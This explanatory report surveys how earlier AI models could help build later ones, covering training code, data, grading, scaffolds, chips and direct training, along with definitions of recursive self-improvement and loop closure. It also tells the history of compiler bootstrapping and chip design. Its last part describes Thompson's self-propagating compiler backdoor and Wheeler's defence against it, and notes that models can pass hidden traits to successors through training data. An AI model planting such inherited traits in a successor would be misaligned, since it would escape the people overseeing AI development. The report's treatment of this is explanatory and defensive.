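# Routes by which AI systems could improve future AI systems

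## How an AI model is built, and where an earlier model can help

An AI system can help improve a later one by writing the code that trains it, producing text for it to learn from, marking its answers, or helping engineers design the chips it runs on. Each way of improving a later system is a route. The earlier model is the predecessor, and the later model is the successor.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how leading AI companies already use their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation contributes to the next. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that by November 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. People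 still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour is determined by a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines a weight as the strength of one connection between two nodes of a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple calculating units. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, rather than setting the weights themselves. A person can therefore read every line of the training code and still not know what a particular weight does.

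### Chips, code and architecture

Building an AI model starts with chips in a data centre. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and engineers use the word "compute" for both that amount and the hardware that performs it. Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a vast amount of data, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An earlier model could help by designing a better chip, though the chip must be manufactured before any model can train on it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey, says that OpenAI reports gains of up to about 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

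Training code is the software that feeds data to the chips, divides the arithmetic among thousands of machines, updates the weights and restarts the work when something fails. Much of the running time is spent on kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If one kernel takes up half of a training run, cutting its time by a tenth shortens the whole run by a twentieth.

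A predecessor could write this code and make it faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company, which makes Claude, gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Code that a company already uses for its largest training runs presumably has less.

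An architecture specifies how many layers a network has, how they connect and what each one computes. Most leading models use the transformer, whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of a text that matter most for interpreting the rest. Developers also choose a learning algorithm, the rule for turning the network's errors into changes to its weights. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which design will do best, so they train small versions, compare them and use the best designs in the full-scale run. The computing power they use for these trials is called experiment compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used for the final training run or for serving customers.

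An earlier model could propose designs and run the trials itself, though models have so far been better at running trials than at proposing designs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent frontier models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This result covers only one technique and comes from an early version of the test.

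According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), turning a good idea into a better model requires researchers to design the improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then merge whatever worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so an earlier model that is excellent at one step may speed up the whole process very little.

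### Pretraining

Before pretraining, developers gather text and other material from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and try to balance topics and languages. An earlier model could sort this material, or write new text where good text is scarce.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training code compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, and it learns a good deal about grammar, facts and patterns of argument because they all help it predict text.

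An earlier model could monitor the training run, which is useful because a stalled run leaves expensive chips idle. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a few lines of context. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two to three days.

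Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this by giving two versions of one small model the same request for advice from someone overwhelmed at work. The version that has only been pretrained treats the request as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked such text as one side of a conversation.

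### Post-training

Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's skills and conduct. Developers do it partly with examples and partly with grades.

For the examples, developers collect good answers to many kinds of request and train the model to reproduce them. This has taken a lot of human labour, and developers increasingly use artificial data instead. An earlier model could write the answers. Training a new model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. The report also says that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher model that already has the skill. That seems right when the new model simply copies the teacher, but it is less obvious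 when developers keep only the best of the teacher's many attempts, because the new model then learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader (any model or program that scores outputs during training) scores it, and the training code changes the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a verifier, a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as running a program against its test suite. No such check exists for tact or helpfulness, so developers ask people which answers they prefer, and may train a separate grader, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. A predecessor could do the grading or set the problems. If it rewards a behavior by mistake, the successor learns that behavior.

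Help at this stage matters more than it used to, because since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while in use. Before then, they came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

### Evaluation and deployment

Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, the testing of a model's skills and safety, until they are satisfied with the results. An earlier model could write the test questions, score the answers and look for failures. Developers also use evaluations to decide which experimental changes to keep, so a faulty test can misdirect months of later work.

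A deployed model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a procedure without changing its weights. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. An earlier model could improve the system by rewriting the scaffold, so the old and new versions may have the same weights. When a company deploys a finished model to its own researchers, that model works on the code, data and tests for the next one.

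A single AI system could in principle carry out every step and train its successor, but Anthropic says "We are not there yet". People still make most of the choices. OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

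### Putting better methods and more chips on one scale

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces AI progress to two sources, more compute and better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including architecture, learning algorithms, data and scaffolds. Researchers compare the two by asking how much compute a better method saves. A compute multiplier is a change in method that yields the same capability from less training compute. If the old method needs 300 units to reach some test score and the new one needs 100, the multiplier is three. The blogger jbetker, in *Compute Multipliers* (2023), took the term from interviews with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

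Effective compute combines the two sources in one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If a company doubles its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute.

Gains of this size are ordinary in AI. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. At that pace, efficiency grows nearly threefold a year, so the gain in the example is about one year's progress. Nobody has a good way to express some other improvements as compute saved, including the changes that made GPT-3.5, a text predictor, far more useful by turning it into the conversational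 ChatGPT.

A similar ratio can describe a researcher instead of a method. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems and compared how much experiment compute they needed to reach the same score. A researcher who matches the best expert with half the experiment compute has a ratio of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A separate coding agent implemented the experiments that the models designed, so the ratio reflects their choice of experiments, not their programming skill. It also covers only experiment compute. Whether more compute-efficient experiments lead to a large compute multiplier for the next model depends on the experiments' results.

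Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up research work but does not by itself supply more chips or data, and that every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. This makes it valuable to avoid wasteful experiments. OpenAI also describes compute as a limiting factor, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Help that stops and help that carries on

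A rewritten prompt can take effect within minutes, and anyone can read it, while a new chip design takes far longer to reach a working data centre. Routes differ in their latency, gain and legibility. Latency is the time from an AI's proposed change until the improved system can propose changes of its own. Gain is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces in the next cycle, so improvements grow from cycle to cycle when gain is above one and shrink when it is below one. Legibility is how well a person can read a change, predict its effect and trace a later effect back to it.

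Some help from an earlier model does not create a feedback loop. If a model writes ten thousand sample replies for a successor that will answer questions about phone bills, the successor gets better at that task, but it never works on another model, so the improvement isn't passed on. A faster kernel can create a loop, because it shortens the training of every later model that uses it, and one of those models may write the next kernel.

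Huxiu counts a change as self-improvement only if it is inherited, meaning that it persists into later uses. A model that gets a hard question right by computing for longer is unchanged the next time somebody uses it, whereas a saved change to its program, scaffold or memory persists. The newsletter Turing Post observes that today's "self-improving" agents mostly improve their own prompts, tools, memory and code. It reserves the word "recursive" for improvements to the process that builds models: the data, architectures, training methods and evaluations. An agent that permanently rewrites its own scaffold therefore meets Huxiu's condition but not Turing Post's standard for "recursive" improvement.

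## What counts as recursive improvement, and how the routes have been classified

Huxiu and Turing Post are both trying to pin down an idea that is about sixty years old. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a single paragraph. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being.
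2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

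The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is less secure because Good compares the machine with the cleverest individual, but thousands of people would presumably have built it over decades. The machine could be better than any one engineer and still be unable to improve on what they had all made together, although running many copies of it would help.

The first half of the fourth step is only implicit in Good's paragraph, and it requires that the improvements not shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, a gain of 0.5. The improvements fade, and their total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) never passes 20. Good gives no reason to expect a gain above one. Whether it would be is an empirical question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot settle.

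### Improving the capacity to improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast Good's thesis as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment". He asked how much extra thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He had earlier used a narrower notion of recursive self-improvement. As summarised in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), that notion counts an improvement only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, not if it only makes the system better at ordinary tasks.

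A bit of notation makes the difference exact. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. One round of improvement is then, in slightly simplified form,

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), F(k)]

where X(k) is version k of the thing that changes, F(k) is the feedback on it and I(k) is the improver. Suppose a company revises its chatbot's instructions every month by one recipe: collect complaints, draft changes, keep whichever changes reduce complaints. X gets better every month and I stays the same. If the chatbot also helps to write a better recipe, I gets better too, and the process is recursive in Yudkowsky's sense. It may still have a gain below one, since an improver can get better by less and less each round.

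A recipe can also start working better without anyone editing it. If the chatbot drafts the changes itself, next month's better chatbot will carry out the same recipe more skilfully. Whether the improver, I(k), has changed then depends on whether it is defined as the written procedure alone or as the procedure plus the model that drafts the changes. Good's machines fit the second definition, because each generation has the same job, designing a successor, and does it better than the last.

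Neither Good's account nor Yudkowsky's requires a single program to rewrite itself. Good describes a machine that designs other machines. He mentions self-alteration only as a fallback, in reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. Good answers that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Yudkowsky's list of investments includes faster computers, which a program cannot get by editing its own code.

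Zhang and colleagues think that access to oneself matters more than this suggests. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or better. He also held that a machine able to reproduce itself must contain a description of itself. By analogy, they argue that a fully autonomous self-improver must be able to recover and modify an adequate description of the unit being improved. They find no evidence that current language models can do this for themselves. The requirement is severe for a bare model but much milder for a whole AI company, which already has its models' weights, code and training records.

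### What the classifications sort by

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) classify the routes by which input to AI development improves. In their software loop, AI improves everything except computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip quality, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. These divisions reflect how long each kind of improvement takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. They expect the software loop to start first and the others to add to it, so an intelligence explosion could be driven by software alone, by software and better chips, or by all three loops.

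They call the choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". They note that the software loop alone could be split into several, since post-training has a much shorter delay than pretraining, and generating data is a different activity from inventing learning algorithms.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes four pathways by which AI might get from human level to superintelligence: scaling up, new paradigms, recursive improvement, and large collectives of cooperating agents. It distinguishes two kinds of recursive improvement. In the first, AI automates AI research. In the second, which the researchers think is plausibly happening already, AI curates or creates training data for the next generation. Davidson and colleagues have no separate loop for cooperation, and would presumably count better-organised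 agents as better software.

A different way to classify the routes is by how much of the work people still do. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and places its own history on a scale leading up to that point. People wrote all the code from 2021 to 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then used agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The fifth stage, "closing the loop", has no date. Researchers in China have proposed a similar five-level scale, which Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes as running from development largely led by people to systems that increasingly direct their own development.

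Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, combine both ways of sorting. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them first by what the system improves. The system improves its behaviour during deployment in 393 papers, its weights through training in 340, the evaluator that defines "better" in 318, and the process of AI research in 139. The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. They then sorted by who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic check such as a test suite judges the change, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything.

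Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group. Very few concern a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, the case Chen and colleagues think has the highest safety stakes. Their count covers only published work, and they point out that outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their internal work.

Liu and colleagues also use two dimensions, but their second asks where the feedback comes from: people, the environment, AI judges, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes with experience. Along the first dimension, the thing that improves may be an output, the model, its scaffold, its environment or the improver. They arrange the research into seven milestones:

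1. revising outputs
2. training the model
3. changing the scaffold
4. generating environments to practise in
5. automating feedback
6. letting agents and environments develop together
7. recursive self-improvement

Only the seventh requires the improver itself to get better. Liu and colleagues stress that a rising score does not establish this, because a fixed improver can also produce better and better agents. A fairer test would give the old and new improvers the same starting system and compare how much each improves it.

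### Three meanings of loop closure

Chen and colleagues use "loop closure" for their question about who validates a change. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) look at more of the cycle, asking how far the system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and applies them without outside intervention. This report uses the term in roughly that broader sense, to mean how many steps of an improvement cycle run without a human doing or deciding them.

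*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "closure" in a third sense, in which it can be high even when people participate substantially, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

An AI system might propose, code and test a thousand changes overnight, leaving one engineer to review them in the morning and approve the good ones. Gong and colleagues would consider most of this loop closed. Chen and colleagues would put it in their least closed group, because a person reviews each change. Under the third usage, closure is high if the engineer is quick and loses few good ideas. People who agree on all the facts about a laboratory could therefore still disagree about whether it has nearly closed the loop.

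Closure is also a poor guide to importance. Gong and colleagues treat it as separate from how long a change lasts and how much of the system it can affect, and they warn that the three do not necessarily increase together. An agent that tunes its own prompts unsupervised has very high closure but may achieve almost nothing. A new architecture could change every later system, yet it has low closure if a team developed it with some help from a model. Anthropic's scale measures how much work has passed from people to AI, so the first case would rank above the second.

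### Five hard cases

*A model revises its own answer.* It might draft a proof, find a gap and repair it. Chen and colleagues count this as self-improvement, although it fails Huxiu's test of inheritance. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) places adaptation within one task at the first of three levels, lasting changes at the second, and changes to the updating mechanism at the third. For Liu and colleagues, keeping the repaired proof improves the agent only if the repair also changes something reusable, such as the agent's weights or scaffold. This view seems right. The case becomes recursive when training uses the results. In STaR, for example, a model generates chains of reasoning, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest.

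When an engineer at an AI company accepts a line of code from autocomplete, that line may go into the training of the next model, which may then power a better autocomplete. This is recursive improvement with very low closure and probably a tiny gain. Chen and colleagues name AI-assisted coding as an example of work with a human in the loop. This use of autocomplete doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but it falls near the bottom of Anthropic's scale.

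*A model's outputs train a rival's model.* The company that made the first model may not know this, and might object if it did. Chen and colleagues' training category covers a system that generates data to update its own weights, so it excludes this case. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates updates that an agent makes to itself from updates that a "teacher" makes, but the teacher is meant to improve the agent, and the first model here is not meant to improve the rival's model. Viewed across the whole industry, this is a case of an earlier model improving a later one. It is recursive if the rival's model then helps build another. Like other distillation, this probably does more to spread capability than to advance it.

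A faster kernel written by a model fits the narrow definition well, because it improves the capacity to make improvements. This holds even though the model's own weights don't change and it gets no better at proofs or conversation. If the kernel cuts a twentieth off each training run, a company can do 20 runs in the time 19 used to take. Davidson and colleagues would classify the kernel as software. In Liu and colleagues' scheme it belongs most naturally to the improver, since it changes how quickly a company can produce the next model.

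*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts using a model's revenue to buy more chips as a hardware feedback loop. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the money would pay for more chips and so for better AI. Davidson and colleagues' central example of chip production is a different mechanism, in which robots build and run the factories. Good anticipated something like the revenue loop, predicting that the feats of people and machines working closely together by about 1980 would attract large grants for further development.

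Revenue from an AI model affects how fast AI improves, but the same sum from an investor would buy the same chips. The model's own work, such as answering customers, contributes nothing to the later model's design or training. It therefore makes sense to treat this as a loop in the wider economy and leave it out of the list of routes.

### Why the schemes disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each scheme defines the system. Zhou and colleagues define it as one agent, made up of a model and its scaffold. Anthropic defines it as a company's whole process for building models, and 80,000 Hours as an economy. A faster kernel is therefore part of the system for Anthropic and 80,000 Hours, but not for Zhou and colleagues.

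The other source of disagreement is how strictly the term is defined, which is where Huxiu and Turing Post differ. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who build software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" even when the model itself stays frozen. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, requires that the improvement process itself also change, and finds few systems that qualify. Zhang and colleagues say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form, in which a system gets better at improving itself. So one researcher can write that recursive self-improvement is already common and another that nobody has achieved it, even though both may be describing the same systems.

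### Whose self?

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Today's agents are many instances of the same trained model. Each improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgment on a particular task. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot yet supply equally good signals for every layer of its own architecture. The phrase "the AI improves itself" obscures which part improves which other part, and who supplied the standard.

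Salvaggio also makes the empirical claim that a loop sealed off from new information will break down into noise, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. The evidence is a 2026 study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up the engineering, but they continued with approaches that had plainly failed when they should have started again.

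*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models the loop at the level of an AI research and development system, not an isolated agent. AI capability raises research productivity, research raises capability after some delay, and the strength of the loop depends on how much the added capability raises productivity in turn. The system that improves doesn't have to be the one doing the improving. A predecessor can help build a successor with different weights, on different chips, at a different company, which is a good reason to drop the word "self" and speak of recursive improvement.

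If the system is defined to include researchers, chip factories and outside data, its continued improvement no longer shows that AI is responsible, because AI laboratories were improving their models before AI could help them. Showing that AI is responsible then requires measuring how much of the improvement AI contributed.

Redrawing the boundary also does not answer the point about noise. Today's development process takes in new data, problems and criticism from people, so it is not the sealed loop that Salvaggio describes. A process without people would need another source of these, such as physical experiments or problems whose answers a program can check. The NeurIPS study is evidence that the agents it tested were weak at recognising failure, but it does not show that a closed loop must degenerate.

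### The seven routes

Davidson and colleagues' software loop covers both a rewritten prompt and a new architecture, so it is too broad for comparing latency, gain and legibility. Dividing it by what the earlier model contributes, and adding chips, gives seven routes.

| Route | What the earlier model does | What the later model gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writes or speeds up training code, kernels and research infrastructure | Faster, cheaper or more reliable training |
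| Architectures and algorithms | Proposes and tests network designs and learning rules | More capability from the same compute |
| Data | Writes, filters or selects training material | Skills and habits stored in its weights |
| Grading | Scores outputs during training | A tendency to produce what scored well |
| Scaffolds | Rewrites prompts, tools, memory and procedures | Better software around the weights |
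| Chips | Helps to design or manufacture chips | More or cheaper compute |
| Direct training of successors | Runs the training of a new model, making the choices itself | Potentially all of the above |

Some categories need a rule to separate them. A change counts as code if it leaves the mathematics of the model and its training unchanged, and as architectures and algorithms if it alters what the network computes or how it learns. A model that removes bad examples before training begins is working on data, while one that scores the successor's attempts during training is grading.

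Direct training overlaps with the other six routes, because a model that trains its successor must write code, choose data and arrange for grading. It has its own row because the model also decides which of its contributions to use, a decision that a person can make on the other routes.

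## Earlier cases of computers helping to build computers

Two of the seven routes, code and chips, are much older than modern AI. Programmers were using compilers to build compilers by the early 1960s, and since the 1970s engineers have used computers to design the chips for later computers.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A processor carries out only machine code, a list of numbers that stand for simple operations, such as adding two values. People prefer to write programs as text in a language like C or Lisp, and this text is called source code. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a file of machine code, called a binary. An interpreter carries out the source code directly, which is usually much slower than running a binary.

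A compiler is itself a program, so its authors can write it in the same language that it translates. At first no compiler for that language exists, so they proceed in steps:

1. They write a simple compiler or interpreter for the language in some other language, often assembly language, a thin notation for machine code.
2. They write the compiler they really want in the new language.
3. They run this second compiler with the help of the first tool and give it its own source code as input.
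4. Out comes a binary of the second compiler, which can translate every later version of its own source.

Programmers call this process bootstrapping, and they call the resulting compiler self-hosting.

The Lisp group at MIT took a few years to produce a compiler that could compile itself. According to Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler*, Robert Brayton began a compiler in assembly language in 1957 and had it working by 1960. Klim Maling wrote another in Lisp itself, but the group apparently dropped it because Brayton's would obviously be faster. Then Brayton left, and his compiler proved hard to maintain. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote its replacement in Lisp around 1961. Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes their description of it as "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively", but adds that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might also qualify as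 the first. Hart and Levin expected compiled functions, including the compiler's own, to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones.

On 22 March 1987, Richard Stallman announced that GCC, the free compiler that much of the world's software still depends on, compiled itself correctly on one type of processor and had recently done so on another. Tower (1987) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *GNU C compiler beta test release*.

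Today the standard procedure builds GCC three times. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the compiler already on the machine builds GCC, the resulting compiler builds GCC again, and that second build of GCC builds it a third time. The last two builds should be identical. GCC's installation guide warns that if they differ, the compiler has probably compiled itself incorrectly.

An example shows why the builds stop changing. Suppose developers add an optimisation that makes every program run 20 per cent faster and takes no extra time to apply. The old compiler takes 60 seconds to compile the compiler's source.

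| Binary | What built it | Applies the new optimisation? | Seconds to compile the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | An earlier version | No | 60 |
| Build 1 | Old compiler | Yes | 60 |
| Build 2 | Build 1 | Yes | 50 |
| Build 3 | Build 2 | Yes | 50 |

Build 1 applies the optimisation to whatever it compiles, but it is no faster itself because the old compiler produced its machine code. Build 2, made by compiling the same source code with build 1, gets the 20 per cent improvement. Build 3, made with build 2, is identical to build 2, because builds 1 and 2 implement the same source code and must translate any input the same way. Build 2 is therefore a fixed point, and further rebuilding brings no more improvement.

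Once recompiling the compiler with itself no longer changes it, only new information can change it further. For instance, GCC can record which parts of itself run most often and then rebuild itself to favour them. In experiments with version 3.3, this made GCC about 7 per cent faster, but repeating the process also eventually stops producing gains.

### Running faster and designing better

Build 2 runs faster than build 1, but it contains no new optimisations. Someone has to invent the next one, and a faster compiler helps only by shortening the wait between experiments. If a developer spends a tenth of the day waiting for the compiler, a 20 per cent speed-up saves a sixth of that time, or less than 2 per cent of the day.

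In practice compilers have become slower, because most new optimisations take time to apply. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (da Silva, Leite and Pereira, 2025) compared versions of GCC released over nine years. Compilation time rose by about 42 per cent, while the run time of the compiled programs fell by about 27 per cent at a high optimisation setting. GCC's developers had accepted slower builds in return for faster programs, and the extra work slowed the compiler by more than any speed it gained from compiling itself.

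In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested, not entirely seriously, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4 per cent a year. This was a rough estimate, based on optimised programs running perhaps four times as fast as unoptimised ones, or two doublings, after about 36 years of compiler research.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test that Proebsting had proposed, comparing standard benchmark programs with and without optimisation. With optimisation, programs that mostly handle whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs ran 8.1 times as fast. Scott calculated that, spread over 45 years of research, these gains come to about 2.8 and 4.9 per cent a year, while hardware was improving by 60 per cent a year. Scott notes that at Proebsting's rate of one doubling every 18 years, a program translated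 by a 25-year-old compiler would run about 2.5 times slower. On a 25-year-old computer, it would run almost 80,000 times slower under Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of chips doubles every 18 to 24 months.

Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, call this kind of test "obvious but wrong", because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Scott's unoptimised builds still included some optimisation. A better test is to run the output of an old compiler and a new one on the same machine, as da Silva and colleagues did. Red Hat (2014) did this with a standard benchmark suite, *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) used a small neural-network program, and the blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) used a library for processing 3D models.

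| Test | Compilers | Years apart | Programs faster by (per cent) | Per year (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Mind, Part II* | GCC 4.1.1 and 4.9.1 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| *On Proebsting's Law* | LLVM 2.7 and 11 | 10 | 10 to 20 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Red Hat | GCC 4.4 and 4.8 | 4 | 10 | 2.4 |
| da Silva and colleagues | GCC 5 and 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.6 |

The highest figure comes from a synthetic program and may not apply to ordinary software. Phoronix's *GCC 8 Through GCC 11 Stable Plus GCC 12 Compiler Benchmarks* found little change in overall speed across 140 tests of versions from the same period. Proebsting's figure of 4 per cent looks too high, as Lopes and Regehr suspected.

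Proebsting concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity than on compiler optimization. *Yannis's Law*, a deliberately provocative reply in the same style, proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years, or grows about 12 per cent a year. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one programmer's experience and an old textbook exercise. But productivity matters more for recursive improvement, because it affects how quickly people can design the next compiler.

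Computers can also do a little of the design work. In the *Collective Mind* experiments, a program tried at least 100 combinations of settings on the 2006 version of GCC, and the neural-network code became 27 per cent faster, a much larger gain than eight years of new releases had brought. Lopes and Regehr propose going further with a superoptimiser, a program that searches for shorter ways to do the same calculation. An automatic prover checks each discovery, and the compiler then applies it as a general rule. One such rule replaces "not a, and not b" with "not (a or b)", which saves an operation.

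In this case the compiler's design would improve, not only its speed. The search would still yield few new rules once it had found most of the worthwhile ones that its notation can express. Lopes and Regehr plan to extend the notation at that point.

### A change that the source code does not show

A compiler can inherit behavior from the compiler that built it, even if that behavior isn't spelled out in its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in a 1984 lecture, starting with a harmless example. C programmers write \v for a vertical tab, whose numerical code is 11. To add this feature to a compiler, a programmer puts the number 11 in the compiler's source and builds it. The new binary translates \v correctly, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, and every later build will still contain the number.

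Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, then used the same trick to hide an attack:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that detects the source of the Unix login program and inserts a back door, which lets the attacker into any account.
2. A second addition detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the output.
3. Thompson built this compiler, installed the binary and restored the original, clean source.

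Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the installed binary gets another corrupted compiler. Thompson warned that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against this. GCC's comparison of its last two builds would also miss the hidden code, because both builds would contain it and therefore match.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. The method, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler from an unrelated source:

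1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary will differ from the suspect one, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but it should behave in the same way.
2. Use this new binary to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect binary.

If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from its source, the two binaries match, because any correct build of that source leads to the same fixed point. A hidden addition makes them differ, unless the second compiler contains the same addition. Wheeler used the method to check GCC and to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Someone still has to read the source, because a match proves only that the binary corresponds to it.

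Wheeler's check works because compilation is exactly repeatable and the source is readable. With a large AI model, two training runs rarely produce identical weights, and nobody can tell from the training code how the model will behave. These differences matter because models, like compilers, can pass hidden traits to their successors, though models do so through training data.

### Chips designed on earlier chips

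Until the early 1970s, engineers usually tested a chip's circuit by building it from separate parts and measuring it. This was a poor guide to how the circuit would behave on the chip, where a mistake meant manufacturing a new one. In 1973, Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson released SPICE, a program they had developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that calculated a circuit's voltages and currents from a list of its components and connections. SPICE automated much of the checking, but engineers still invented the circuit, and much of the layout (the pattern of shapes that a factory prints on the silicon) was still done by hand.

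Each chip factory had its own long list of rules about how wide and how far apart the shapes in a layout had to be. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox simplified layout. In *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), they gave a short set of rules in multiples of a single length, so that designers could reuse much of a layout when factories learned to print smaller shapes. Simple rules also made it easier for programs to check a layout or generate its repetitive parts. People who had never worked in a chip factory could design chips. In late 1979, Conway's group collected 82 designs from universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and had finished chips about a month after the submission deadline.

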